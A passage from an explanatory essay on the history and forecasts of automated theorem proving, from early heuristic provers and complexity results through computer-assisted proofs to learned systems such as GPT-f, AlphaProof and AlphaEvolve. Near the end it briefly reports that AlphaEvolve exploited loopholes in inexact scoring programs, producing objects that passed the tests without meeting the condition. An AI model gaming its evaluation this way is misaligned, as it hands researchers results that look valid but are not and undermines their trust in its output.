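and the program only needs to make each part smaller than ε/2. Calculus students learn the same trick. The program also had separate routines for simplifying algebra and for solving inequalities, so it did not have to derive every small fact from axioms.

In a 1977 survey, Bledsoe reviewed such methods, including built-in knowledge, rewriting rules, analogy and advice from a human user. His work is good evidence against the idea that a prover must search blindly. But it also supports Lighthill's third premise, because a mathematician had written the limit heuristic specifically for limits. A prover for another branch of mathematics would need new heuristics, which somebody would have to devise.

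Lighthill would probably have approved. He expected theorem proving to advance through "far more detailed observation of how mathematicians actually prove theorems".

### What the results about difficulty prove

People often support the pessimistic argument with mathematical results about how hard it is to find proofs. Stephen Wolfram's note *Automated theorem proving*, for example, presents NP-completeness as underlining that resolution could not be expected to make proving theorems easy. These results are correct, but they are weaker as forecasts than they look.

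**Undecidability.** In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would take any axioms and any conjecture and, in finite time, either produce a proof or correctly answer that none exists. Beeson recounts how Turing showed that no such procedure exists. The result holds for first-order logic, the formal name for the predicate logic in Wang's programs.

A program can still find a proof of every provable statement by trying all possible proofs in order of length, but it has no general way to know when to give up. No program can calculate, from a statement alone, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, because it could then try every proof up to that limit and, if none worked, conclude that none exists. So even the shortest proofs of some short statements must be extraordinarily long. The result does not identify any theorem that mathematicians want to prove as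 one of these, and mathematicians have no general way to know when to give up either. Wang's program proved most of the theorems of predicate logic that he gave it, although predicate logic as a whole is undecidable. Dreyfus was therefore wrong to use undecidability to mark off the hard areas, since undecidable areas contain many easy theorems.

**NP-completeness.** A tautology is a formula of propositional logic that is true whichever of its letters are true or false. Checking every combination takes 2ⁿ cases for *n* letters, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 letters. Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, showed that every yes-or-no question for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time reduces to recognising tautologies. Polynomial time means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

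One such question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most *n* lines, because a proof checker can quickly verify any proposed proof. A fast method for recognising all tautologies would therefore also provide a fast method for finding every reasonably short proof in mathematics. Most computer scientists take this as a strong reason to think that no such method exists. Cook did not prove that, and the question, known as P versus NP, is still an open Millennium Prize Problem.

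Even if the expected answer is correct, it concerns only methods that are fast on every case. A method can be impractically slow on some formulas and still be fast on the ones people care about. Wang's program for recognising propositional tautologies, for instance, was fast on all the ones he took from *Principia*.

**Haken's lower bound.** In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. The principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Encoding the problem for 11 pigeons and 10 holes takes 561 clauses, 11 to state that each pigeon is in some hole and 550 to state, for each hole, that no two pigeons are in it together.

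Haken's theorem is in one respect worse news than the branching arithmetic, because even a heuristic that always chose the right step would still have a proof too long to write down. The theorem also does not depend on any unproved assumption. But it applies only to resolution, and people prove the pigeonhole principle in a line or two by counting. The obstacle was the language in which the prover had to write its proof. Cook had shown in 1976 that if a resolution prover can also introduce new definitions, it has proofs of the principle whose length grows only as a fixed power of the number of holes.

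### How far the argument reaches

The first two premises hold for uninformed search. If a program has no method for selecting promising steps, faster machines will only let it find proofs a few steps longer. This was a good reason to doubt Gelernter's estimate of three years.

Even so, the usual count of sequences overstates the work, because it includes the same proof again each time the steps come in a different order. Ten independent steps can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways. A program that stores its results and deletes duplicates avoids much of this repetition. In the pigeon-free example above, twelve combinations gave only eight different clauses.

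Wolfram's experience is a rough test of the argument from combinatorial explosion. He had tried provers at various times since the 1970s and found they needed extensive human help with anything non-trivial. When he tried the latest ones in the late 1990s, he was surprised that some could routinely produce proofs hundreds of steps long with little or no guidance. With ten choices per step, a 200-step proof would be one of 10²⁰⁰ sequences, so these programs must have avoided almost all of them. Wolfram Science limits the strongest praise to problems consisting only of equations, where specialised methods work well. The test therefore shows that proof length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary mathematics.

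The argument also leaves out how mathematicians choose theorems. They work on questions that connect with what they know, rather than on provable statements picked at random, and they find long proofs while considering very few of the possible steps. People, at least, therefore have some way of guiding the search. Dreyfus accepted this, which is why he was interested in the chess player. To justify pessimism about computers, he also had to claim that no digital program could guide a search in the same way, and the combinatorial explosion does not support that claim.

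Lighthill's forecast was largely right for the period it covered. By 2000 there was no general program that could learn and use a large body of knowledge, and his correspondents' hopes for the 1980s and the end of the century had not come true. Dreyfus was right that the theorem predicted for 1967 was a long way off. His longer-range claim was wrong, because digital computers produced all the machine proofs that followed, starting with the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

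Dreyfus can be read more kindly. He quoted Shannon, who thought that pattern recognition might need a computer that naturally worked in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That fairly describes a modern neural network. Dreyfus expected such a machine to need entirely different hardware, but engineers ended up simulating it on digital chips.

### Ideas about what would end the explosion

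The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who wrote the main reply to Lighthill, was one of several people in these debates who described what was missing. He wanted programs that could use general heuristics to develop specific ones for each subject. He admitted that no solution was in sight and thought nobody could know "how far (or how soon)" good heuristics would overcome the combinatorial problem. That position is reasonable, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it doesn't predict how much progress there would be or when.

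The computer scientist Roger Needham, commenting in the same volume, doubted that many general principles about heuristics were left to find. He described heuristics as guesses about where to look, such as going to London first on the way from Cambridge to Edinburgh. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, was more hopeful and listed several learning methods that researchers already had. One was adjusting a program's numerical parameters in response to results, which is broadly how neural networks learn now. Michie did not present this method as the answer to the combinatorial explosion in theorem proving.

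McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would get well beyond amateur level by 1978, and he lost. He could not see how to set a date for master-level play, which he thought would require programs to recognise general patterns on the board. He thought that one of the general schemes for intelligent behaviour would probably prove adequate in the end, but he asked their inventors to express their hopes more cautiously.

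Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser may have come closest to the eventual answer, in a 1960 article on pattern recognition that Dreyfus quotes. They thought that people's ability to prove theorems depended on picking out relevant patterns, and that machine problem solving would produce only isolated successes until programs could do the same. The most important kind of learning was still missing, because no program could generate its own features, the properties it uses to tell patterns apart. They could "barely guess" how to overcome this and gave no date. Models that learned their own features began to guide the search for proofs more than fifty years later.

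## 1976 to 2016, open problems settled by computer before machine learning

Between 1976 and 2016, computers helped settle several well-known open problems without machine learning. Each time, people first put the problem into a form that kept the combinatorial explosion manageable. The table shows how people and computers divided the work on four of these problems.

| Result | What people did | What the computer did | Size of the computation |
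|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (1976) | Reduced all maps to a finite list of cases | Checked every case | About 1,200 hours |
| Robbins conjecture (1996) | Showed that a simpler statement would be enough | Found a proof of the simpler statement | 8 days on one processor |
| Kepler conjecture (1998) | Reduced all packings to about 5,000 arrangements | Calculated a limit for each | About 100,000 optimisation problems |
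| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016) | Turned the question into propositional logic and designed the search | Ruled out every colouring | 2 days on 800 processor cores |

### Reducing a theorem to a list of cases

The four-colour theorem covers infinitely many maps, so a program cannot try them all. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on a 19th-century idea. If some maps needed five colours, one with the fewest countries among them could not contain a country with only three neighbours. Removing that country would leave a smaller map that needs only four colours, and the country could then go back in with a colour that none of its neighbours has.

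Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so a proof of the four colour theorem seems to need only a few cases. Alfred Kempe published such a proof in 1879. Colton notes that mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with almost 1,500 larger groups of countries. They argued, mostly by hand, that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these groups. Their program then showed for each group that no smallest counterexample could contain it.

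According to Beeson, the journal's editors asked for an independent program to check the result. Critics still complained that nobody could repeat the calculation by hand. Neil Robertson and colleagues published a much simpler proof in the 1990s, but it had 633 cases and still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier later wrote a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the calculations. In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Wiedijk described it as the most impressive formalisation in existence.

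Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Spheres can sit anywhere, so there are infinitely many possible packings. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson found a way to score the surroundings of each sphere, which left only about 5,000 types of arrangement that could score higher than the pyramid. A computer calculated an upper limit on the score for each type, and no limit exceeded the pyramid's score.

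Twelve referees examined the proof for the *Annals of Mathematics*. After several years they were 99% certain that it was correct, but they could not vouch for all the calculations. In response, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to write a complete formal proof, which finished in August 2014 (Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk 2016). Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. The formal proof was a major achievement in verification, but it involved very little automatic discovery, because people had found the argument and written it out for the checker.

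### Ruling out every colouring

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. One such triple is 3, 4 and 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer. In May 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that no such colouring exists. It is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not once 7,825 is included.

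There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, which is more than 10²³⁰⁰. To avoid going through them, the three researchers turned each triple into two clauses:

```
Red(3) or Red(4) or Red(5)                  not all blue
not Red(3) or not Red(4) or not Red(5)      not all red
```

Their program first fixed the colours of some carefully chosen numbers, which split the problem into about a million smaller ones. A solver then guessed further colours in each. When its guesses led to a contradiction, it identified which ones caused it and added a clause forbidding that combination, which can rule out an enormous number of colourings. In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (Muehlhauser 2013), Urban, who combined theorem proving with machine learning, explained that adding such a clause is just a correct resolution inference.

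The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A separate program checked it, and anyone can rebuild it from a compressed file of 68 gigabytes. It is too long for anyone to read, and it gives no insight into why the limit is 7,825.

Even a finite question may be out of reach. In 2016 mathematicians did not know how many people a party needs before it must include five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers. The smallest number not ruled out was 43. A party of 43 people has 903 pairs, which gives about 10²⁷¹ possible patterns of acquaintance. That is far fewer than the colourings in the Pythagorean problem, yet no computer had settled whether 43 people were enough.

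### A search in a very small language

Of the four proofs, only the Robbins proof came from a program searching for an argument of the kind a mathematician might write. The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that one equation was enough to define it, together with the rules that the terms of a sum can be reordered and regrouped. Herbert Robbins thought a slightly simpler equation would do. With + for "or" and n for "not", the two equations are:

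```
Huntington:   n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x
Robbins:      n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

Neither man could find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem (McCune 1996, *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*). William McCune wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory, where people had been working on the conjecture since about 1979. His colleague Larry Wos had suggested that Steven Winker look for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Helped by earlier computer searches, Winker proved by hand that it was enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). In a Boolean algebra this is trivial, because D can equal C.

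EQP therefore only had to prove that such a pair always exists. Beeson describes EQP as deriving Huntington's equation from Robbins's, which also credits the program with Winker's step. A prover did prove that step automatically in 1996, but a person had supplied the intermediate result, which spared the programs most of the search.

EQP itself also kept the search small. It treated sums as identical if they differed only in the order or grouping of their terms. A sum of five different terms can be ordered and grouped in 1,680 ways, and a simpler prover might have spent its time converting one into another. EQP also discarded any equation above a set size, a heuristic that could have removed an equation the proof needed.

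McCune had to experiment with these settings, running the program many times, studying the output and adjusting the search. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes his explanation that it had not been a matter of "pushing a button". The successful run took place in the background, and according to Beeson nobody noticed that it had finished until a day later. EQP could not produce a fully detailed proof, so McCune used its result to help another prover, Otter, find one. A simple checking program then verified Otter's proof.

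In *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, Argonne National Laboratory listed a few theoretical applications of the theorem and no practical ones. It also objected to the newspaper's claim that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy.

### Why these methods did not spread

In about 2003, Beeson estimated that fewer than 100 theorems had first been proved by computer. Reducing a theorem to cases takes an idea specific to that theorem. Finding the idea is often most of the work, and for many problems nobody had found one. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a claim about the infinitely many zeros of a certain function. By 2004 computers had confirmed it for the first ten trillion zeros, but this did not bring mathematicians any closer to a proof.

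The approach that worked for Robbins depended on the problem having only three short equations and two operations. Urban told Muehlhauser that in larger theories, a prover's search often exploded even on problems mathematicians considered quite easy. An ordinary theorem may depend on any of thousands of definitions and earlier results. Including irrelevant ones adds useless steps to the search, and leaving out a necessary one makes the proof impossible.

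By 2013 programs could often choose the relevant results without human help, but only for simple problems. They could prove about 47% of Flyspeck's roughly 14,000 small lemmas. People still had to state every lemma, and the ones the programs proved were close to results already in the library.

Many theorems were also hard to state in a formal language. Wiedijk checked whether the five leading proof systems of 2007 could express four statements that most mathematicians would find unproblematic, and none could express all four well. Mizar, one of the oldest, had no natural way to write a double integral of an infinite sum. Three others had trouble with "every field has an algebraic closure", a standard theorem of algebra, because their languages had no good way to state theorems about all fields at once.

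Formalising mathematics was slow as well. The mathematician John Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Wiedijk that one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week to formalise. The provers therefore had small libraries, and programs had few formal proofs from which to learn how mathematicians reason.

### The forecasts of Cohen, Fredkin, QED, Gowers and Urban

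Paul Cohen, who won a Fields Medal for his work in logic, expected computers to replace mathematicians. The familiar wording comes from Reuben Hersh, who recalled in 2016 that Cohen had enraged him with this prediction forty years earlier, and added in brackets "at some unspecified future time" (quoted in Harris, 2021, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*). Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* includes the bracketed words in its quotation of Cohen, although they look like Hersh's comment that Cohen gave no date. Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result* (2021) describes a similar conversation that its author remembers having with Cohen in 1983. Cohen very probably held this view, but his prediction can't be scored without a date.

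In January 1984 the Fredkin Foundation offered $100,000 for the first computer to make a major mathematical discovery. The announcement, reprinted in AIList Digest (1984), required "a mathematical work of distinction" for which a program had found some of the pivotal ideas automatically. Those ideas could not have been implicit in the program from the start. Woody Bledsoe led the committee that was to settle the rules.

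The American Mathematical Society (AMS) later took over the foundation's prizes for theorem proving. The highest, the Leibniz Prize, appears to be the 1984 prize under a new name. According to the AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, the winning result had to be good enough to compete for one of the society's established prizes or even a Fields Medal. Wang, Robinson and Bledsoe received a smaller prize for foundational work, but the society lists no winner of the Leibniz Prize, and the funding eventually ended. The makers of Deep Blue won the foundation's similar prize for chess in 1997.

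The prize shows that serious mathematicians thought a major discovery by machine was possible, though it was not a forecast and had no deadline. It also shows that the Robbins proof did not meet their standard, which the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026 surely would have met. The society has since revived only the smaller prize, now $5,000 a year for formal verification (Riehl, 2026, *Milestone Prize in Formal Verification*).

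*The QED Manifesto* (1994) proposed a single computer library of all important mathematics, with every proof mechanically checked. An anonymous group wrote it, and Wiedijk names Robert Boyer as one of the main people involved. It predicted that mathematicians would have a useful system "in the relatively near term". It also estimated that experts could formalise a proof in at most ten times as long as a skilled mathematician takes to write it at the level of an advanced undergraduate textbook. A figure of one 40-hour week per page is consistent with this estimate only if writing the page takes at least four hours.

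The forecast failed. Wiedijk wrote in 2007 that the future it described "has not happened", mainly because very few people were working on formalisation. Formalising a theorem brought little benefit except certainty about a result that most mathematicians already believed. Formal proofs also looked like computer code, which put mathematicians off. In *QED Reloaded* (2016), Kohlhase and Rabe agreed that the plan had never led to the system it described. Mathlib is the closest to it today, more than thirty years after the manifesto.

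The group also wrote that the system would be useful mainly for writing up finished proofs, and "perhaps possibly never" for finding the insights behind deep results. That prediction looks too pessimistic now that programs use proof checkers to test their own attempts.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote in his essay *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000) that computers could become good enough at proving theorems during the 21st century to transform pure mathematics. He expected them to be useful assistants before then, and illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. A mathematician asks whether every set of whole numbers that is large enough, in a certain sense, must contain three that are equally spaced. The computer points out a trivial answer, suggests a method that does not help, and then supplies a useful example.

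Gowers was right about the direction, and the order of events was much as he described. His timing is harder to judge. The forecast has held up well so far if he meant 2099 as an outer limit, but any readers who took him to mean that the change would come late in the century expected it several decades too late.

Urban's forecast is the easiest to check. In December 2013, when provers helped by machine learning could prove 47% of Flyspeck's lemmas and 40% of those in Mizar's library, he predicted that provers would reach 80% on both within 20 years, using the same hardware and library versions. In 2014 he turned this into a public bet, with 60% after ten years as an intermediate target.

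Urban's group had reached 75% on Mizar by July 2021 (Urban 2024, *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving*). The test was slightly different, because the provers had more time and, for the 75% figure, could use the earlier results that appear in the human proof. When the provers had to choose those results themselves, they reached about 60%. A straight line from 40% in 2013 to 80% in 2033 passes through 60% in 2023, so Urban was on schedule or slightly ahead. The language models of 2026 could probably exceed 80%, but they would not count toward his prediction, because they need far more computing power than he allowed.

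Urban also said that programs might be able to translate most mathematics textbooks into formal language within 20 years, which he called "quite reachable". He had introduced his forecasts with the remark that AI predictions "usually happen, but often take longer than expected". This one took less time than he forecast, as AI systems were formalising much harder material by 2026.

### The next ten years as they looked in 2016

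A careful observer in 2016 could have expected larger versions of the Pythagorean calculation, more formal proofs of known theorems, and a gradual rise in the share of easy lemmas that programs could prove. Past results gave no reason to expect a general-purpose prover to settle a famous open problem by 2026, and a probability of a few per cent would have been reasonable. No prover had found a proof of comparable fame in the twenty years since the Robbins proof. Beeson had written that a 500-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent", and that was still true.

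The observer would also have had good reasons not to go much lower. Almost all the evidence came from provers with hand-written heuristics, built by a small and poorly funded field. Urban said the field's large projects often kept going only because of a few very determined individuals. Slow progress under those conditions is weak evidence about what a large investment could achieve. Urban also thought existing provers were so simple that somebody might find a completely new approach. His own system already improved by learning from the proofs it found. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo used learned heuristics to beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game with far too many positions for an exhaustive search.

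The observer would have become more pessimistic after asking the people who knew the most. Barendregt used to ask people when the future described in *The QED Manifesto* would arrive, and he told Wiedijk that those with more experience of formalisation gave later dates. The answers ranged from "it already is here!" to about fifty years. The experienced people knew how long it took a person to formalise a page of mathematics. This helped them predict how fast people would build the library, but was little help in predicting how soon a program could do the work for them.

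## 2016 to 2026, learned models that guide the search for proofs

Until 2016, provers relied mainly on handwritten heuristics. Over the next ten years, researchers replaced most of these with heuristics that a model learns from data or from its own attempts. A learned heuristic makes the program more likely to pick a useful step, though it doesn't make the proof any shorter. Over a long proof, even a modest improvement in choosing steps has a very large effect.

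### The arithmetic of guided search

Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a program guesses each one correctly with probability *p*. An attempt succeeds only if all 20 guesses are right, which has probability *p*²⁰, so the program needs 1/*p*²⁰ attempts on average. If it picks blindly among ten options at each step, *p* is 0.1 and it needs about 10²⁰ attempts. A learned heuristic that raises *p* to 0.7 reduces that to about 1,250.

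| Chance of guessing each step | Attempts for 20 steps | Attempts for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | About 1 million | About 10³⁰ |
| 0.7 | About 1,250 | About 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | About 8 | About 38,000 |

The growth is still exponential, as the last column shows, but a good enough heuristic makes it slow enough to live with.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that every step must be right. In practice, a model with a blind spot repeats the same mistake across attempts, so it does worse than the table suggests. On the other hand, most theorems have several proofs, and a program can return to an earlier position without starting again.

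Going back helps most if the program can detect which step was wrong. If a perfect judge could immediately identify whether each step was right, a program with *p* = 0.1 would need about ten guesses per step, or 200 in all. No such judge exists for hard theorems, but a model can learn to approximate one. The stronger systems therefore learn both a policy, which proposes steps, and a value function, which estimates how promising a position is.

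### Choosing lemmas and writing steps

The first large application of deep learning to theorem proving selected relevant lemmas without changing the search itself. In *DeepMath* (2016), Alemi, Chollet, Josef Urban and colleagues trained neural networks to do this for Mizar's library of about 58,000 theorems. A network took the conjecture and a possible lemma as input, each as a string of symbols, and estimated the probability that the lemma would help. A conventional prover called E then received the highest-ranked lemmas, starting with 16 and eventually up to 1,024.

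E proved 67.9% of the test theorems with the networks' rankings and 65.1% with an older learning method that compared formulas by human-designed features. The gain was small, and the test included only theorems that provers could already prove when given the right lemmas. But the networks had learned their own features, which was the kind of learning that Selfridge and Neisser had found missing in 1960. The networks and the older method also helped E prove different theorems, and all the methods together reached 80.9%. Two of the networks led to automatic proofs of another 823 theorems that no prover had proved before.

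Four years later, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model that wrote the proof steps itself. GPT-f was built at OpenAI and had the same general design as GPT-3. It worked in Metamath, a formal language whose only rule is to substitute expressions into earlier theorems.

Their example of a difficult step comes from the proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The proof can start from the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal shows that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but B could be anything, so the branching factor is infinite and no program can try every option. The library's proof uses 4 + 1 for B, which appears nowhere in the goal. A language model can suggest a likely B because it has seen many similar proofs.

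For each goal, GPT-f wrote 32 possible steps. A checker discarded the invalid ones, and the rest produced new goals. The program next worked on the goal it had reached by the most probable sequence of steps, and continued until it found a proof or reached its limit on the number of goals. It proved 56.22% of about 1,000 theorems it had not trained on, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. It also found shorter proofs of 23 theorems in the Metamath library, and the library's maintainers adopted them.

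### Tree search with a learned policy and value

GPT-f tended to spread its search across many short sequences of steps, because a long sequence is almost always less probable than a short one. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) borrowed a better method from DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

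Their program, from Meta, repeats three operations. It selects a promising part of the tree of goals, asks the policy for new steps there, and passes the estimated value of the resulting goals back up the tree. For Metamath and Lean, it selects at each goal *g* the step *t* with the highest score:

score(*g*, *t*) = *Q*(*g*, *t*) + *c* × *P*(*t* | *g*) × √*N*(*g*) / (1 + *C*(*g*, *t*))

| Term | Meaning |
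|---|---|
| *Q*(*g*, *t*) | The average value found so far after taking step *t*, from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (proved) |
| *P*(*t* \| *g*) | The probability that the policy gives to step *t* |
| *N*(*g*) | How often the search has chosen any step at this goal |
| *C*(*g*, *t*) | How often it has chosen step *t* here, counting searches still under way |
| *c* | A constant that sets how much weight untested steps receive |

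The first part of the score favours steps that have led to good results. The second favours steps that the policy rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

For example, let *c* be 1, and suppose the search has tried step A 15 times and step B once. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, and their average values so far are 0.2 and 0.1. A's score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.35, and B's is 0.1 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.70. The search tries B next, even though B has a lower probability and a lower average value, because one try is little evidence. If B's average stays at 0.1, A has the higher score after three more tries of B.

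In a proof, unlike a board game, a step can split a goal into several subgoals, and the proof needs all of them. The program therefore multiplies their values, so two subgoals with values of 0.9 and 0.5 give the original goal a value of 0.45. This treats the subgoals as independent, which is a simplification, but it keeps the search from spending time on easy subgoals when another subgoal of the same goal is impossible.

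With this search, a model trained only on human proofs proved 65.4% of a set of Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. The program then trained on its own searches, using the steps of each proof it found as examples for the policy and the solved and failed goals as examples for the value. Its success rate on the same theorems rose to 82.6%. That figure slightly overstates the method's performance because the program had trained on those statements, though it was never given their proofs. On theorems left out of this training, the rate rose from 61.2% to 72.4%.

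Lample and colleagues tested whether the program did better only because it had more tries. They gave the same number of tries to a model that did not learn. It levelled off at 66%, while the one that learned passed 74% and was still improving after a week.

### Exact feedback and AlphaProof

This kind of training works because a proof checker can check every attempt. The program can make millions of attempts with no person reading them, and a wrong proof never passes as a right one. If an imperfect grader accepted even 1% of wrong proofs, then 10,000 attempts by the program that succeeds once in 1,250 would yield 8 correct proofs and about 100 wrong ones that passed. More than nine-tenths of the accepted proofs would be wrong, and training on them would make the program more likely to repeat their errors.

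Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took this approach furthest. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that proposes steps in Lean and estimates how many more steps a proof will take. The network was trained in three stages.

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text.
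2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's successful attempts more likely.

The third stage needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each, producing about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were presumably wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and a mistranslated problem still has a definite answer. Practicing on these statements took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips for 20 days.

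For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practised on those before returning to the original. The table shows how computing time per problem affected its results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The results exclude geometry because Mathlib did not cover it well enough.

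| Computing time per problem | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% |

The last row represents 360,000 times as much computing as the first, but less than twice as many solved problems. Training helped more than additional search did. The finished network solved about 30% of these problems with only 300 search steps each, and earlier versions of the same network could not solve that many even with far more steps.

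Checking proofs takes relatively little computation, but the amount can still matter. The Meta group's Lean experiments used 200 provers, each with 48 processor cores to run Lean. *h1* (2026) reports that a more recent prover found no acceptable proof of one open problem because every attempt exceeded Lean's time limit.

### Models that reason in ordinary language

While these systems learned to write formal steps, general language models were getting better at mathematics in English. Aarhus University describes such formal and informal systems as the two main lines of current work. An informal model can use all published mathematics, most of which nobody has translated into a formal language. It can also sketch a strategy before filling in details, but it makes convincing mistakes.

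In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on whether a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on an answer. Nobody had proved that it does. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving wrong proofs that had useful steps before the error. Ryu saved the correct parts and fed them back. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. In effect, he did by hand what a proof checker does, and his patience limited the number of attempts.

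The error rate becomes a serious problem when nobody has chosen the question carefully. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, writes proofs in ordinary language, then checks and revises them itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Aletheia went through 700 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four open ones without human help. However, of 200 solutions that experts graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", so they had to read about 15 for every good one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the 6.5% figure as a reason for formal proofs.

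A natural remedy is to combine the two lines of work. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between reasoning in ordinary language and pieces of Lean code, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which also combines informal and formal reasoning. On miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems in Lean, they reached 80.7% and 88.9%, compared with 41.0% for the earlier HyperTree Proof Search. The newer models were also stronger in other ways, so the combination cannot account for all of the improvement.

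Separate systems can also divide the work. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument for Erdős problem 728, and Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the problem the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The problem was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. The proof existed only as Lean code, so ChatGPT was used to help turn it back into readable prose for the writeup.

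### AlphaEvolve's search for constructions

Some mathematical problems require finding an object rather than a proof, such as the densest arrangement of some shapes in a box. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for such objects by writing programs. A language model repeatedly modifies the best programs so far, and a separate program runs each new version and scores the result.

For most of its problems, AlphaEvolve writes a program that searches for the object within a time limit of perhaps 100 seconds, rather than one that builds it directly. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can therefore produce a search heuristic that conventional computing uses to search quickly through millions of candidates.

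Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved and some open. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team got each in a day or two, often outside their areas of expertise.

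In the same trial, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring when the feedback was inexact. For instance, when the scoring program tested a condition at a limited number of points, AlphaEvolve could find an object that met the condition at those points but not between them. People then had to repair the scoring program and start again.

Human knowledge still made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a small set of points with a certain geometric property, and its answers were clearly worse than the best known. They repeated the experiment, adding only that a set of the best known size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found better sets and eventually matched that size. The researchers concluded that it was good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that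 needed a deep new idea.

In one case the team linked three systems. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for infinitely many cases, the language model Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. All three steps worked in three dimensions, but in four dimensions Deep Think's proof used ideas too advanced for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

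### A language model and Lean in a loop

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reported the first large test of formal proof search on open problems. An agent called AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement and solved nine, including both halves of a question from 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

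The agent's main component was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model. It wrote a proof in Lean, marking gaps with `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder, and could send those gaps to AlphaProof. A pool of other models ranked the unfinished proofs so that new attempts could build on the best.

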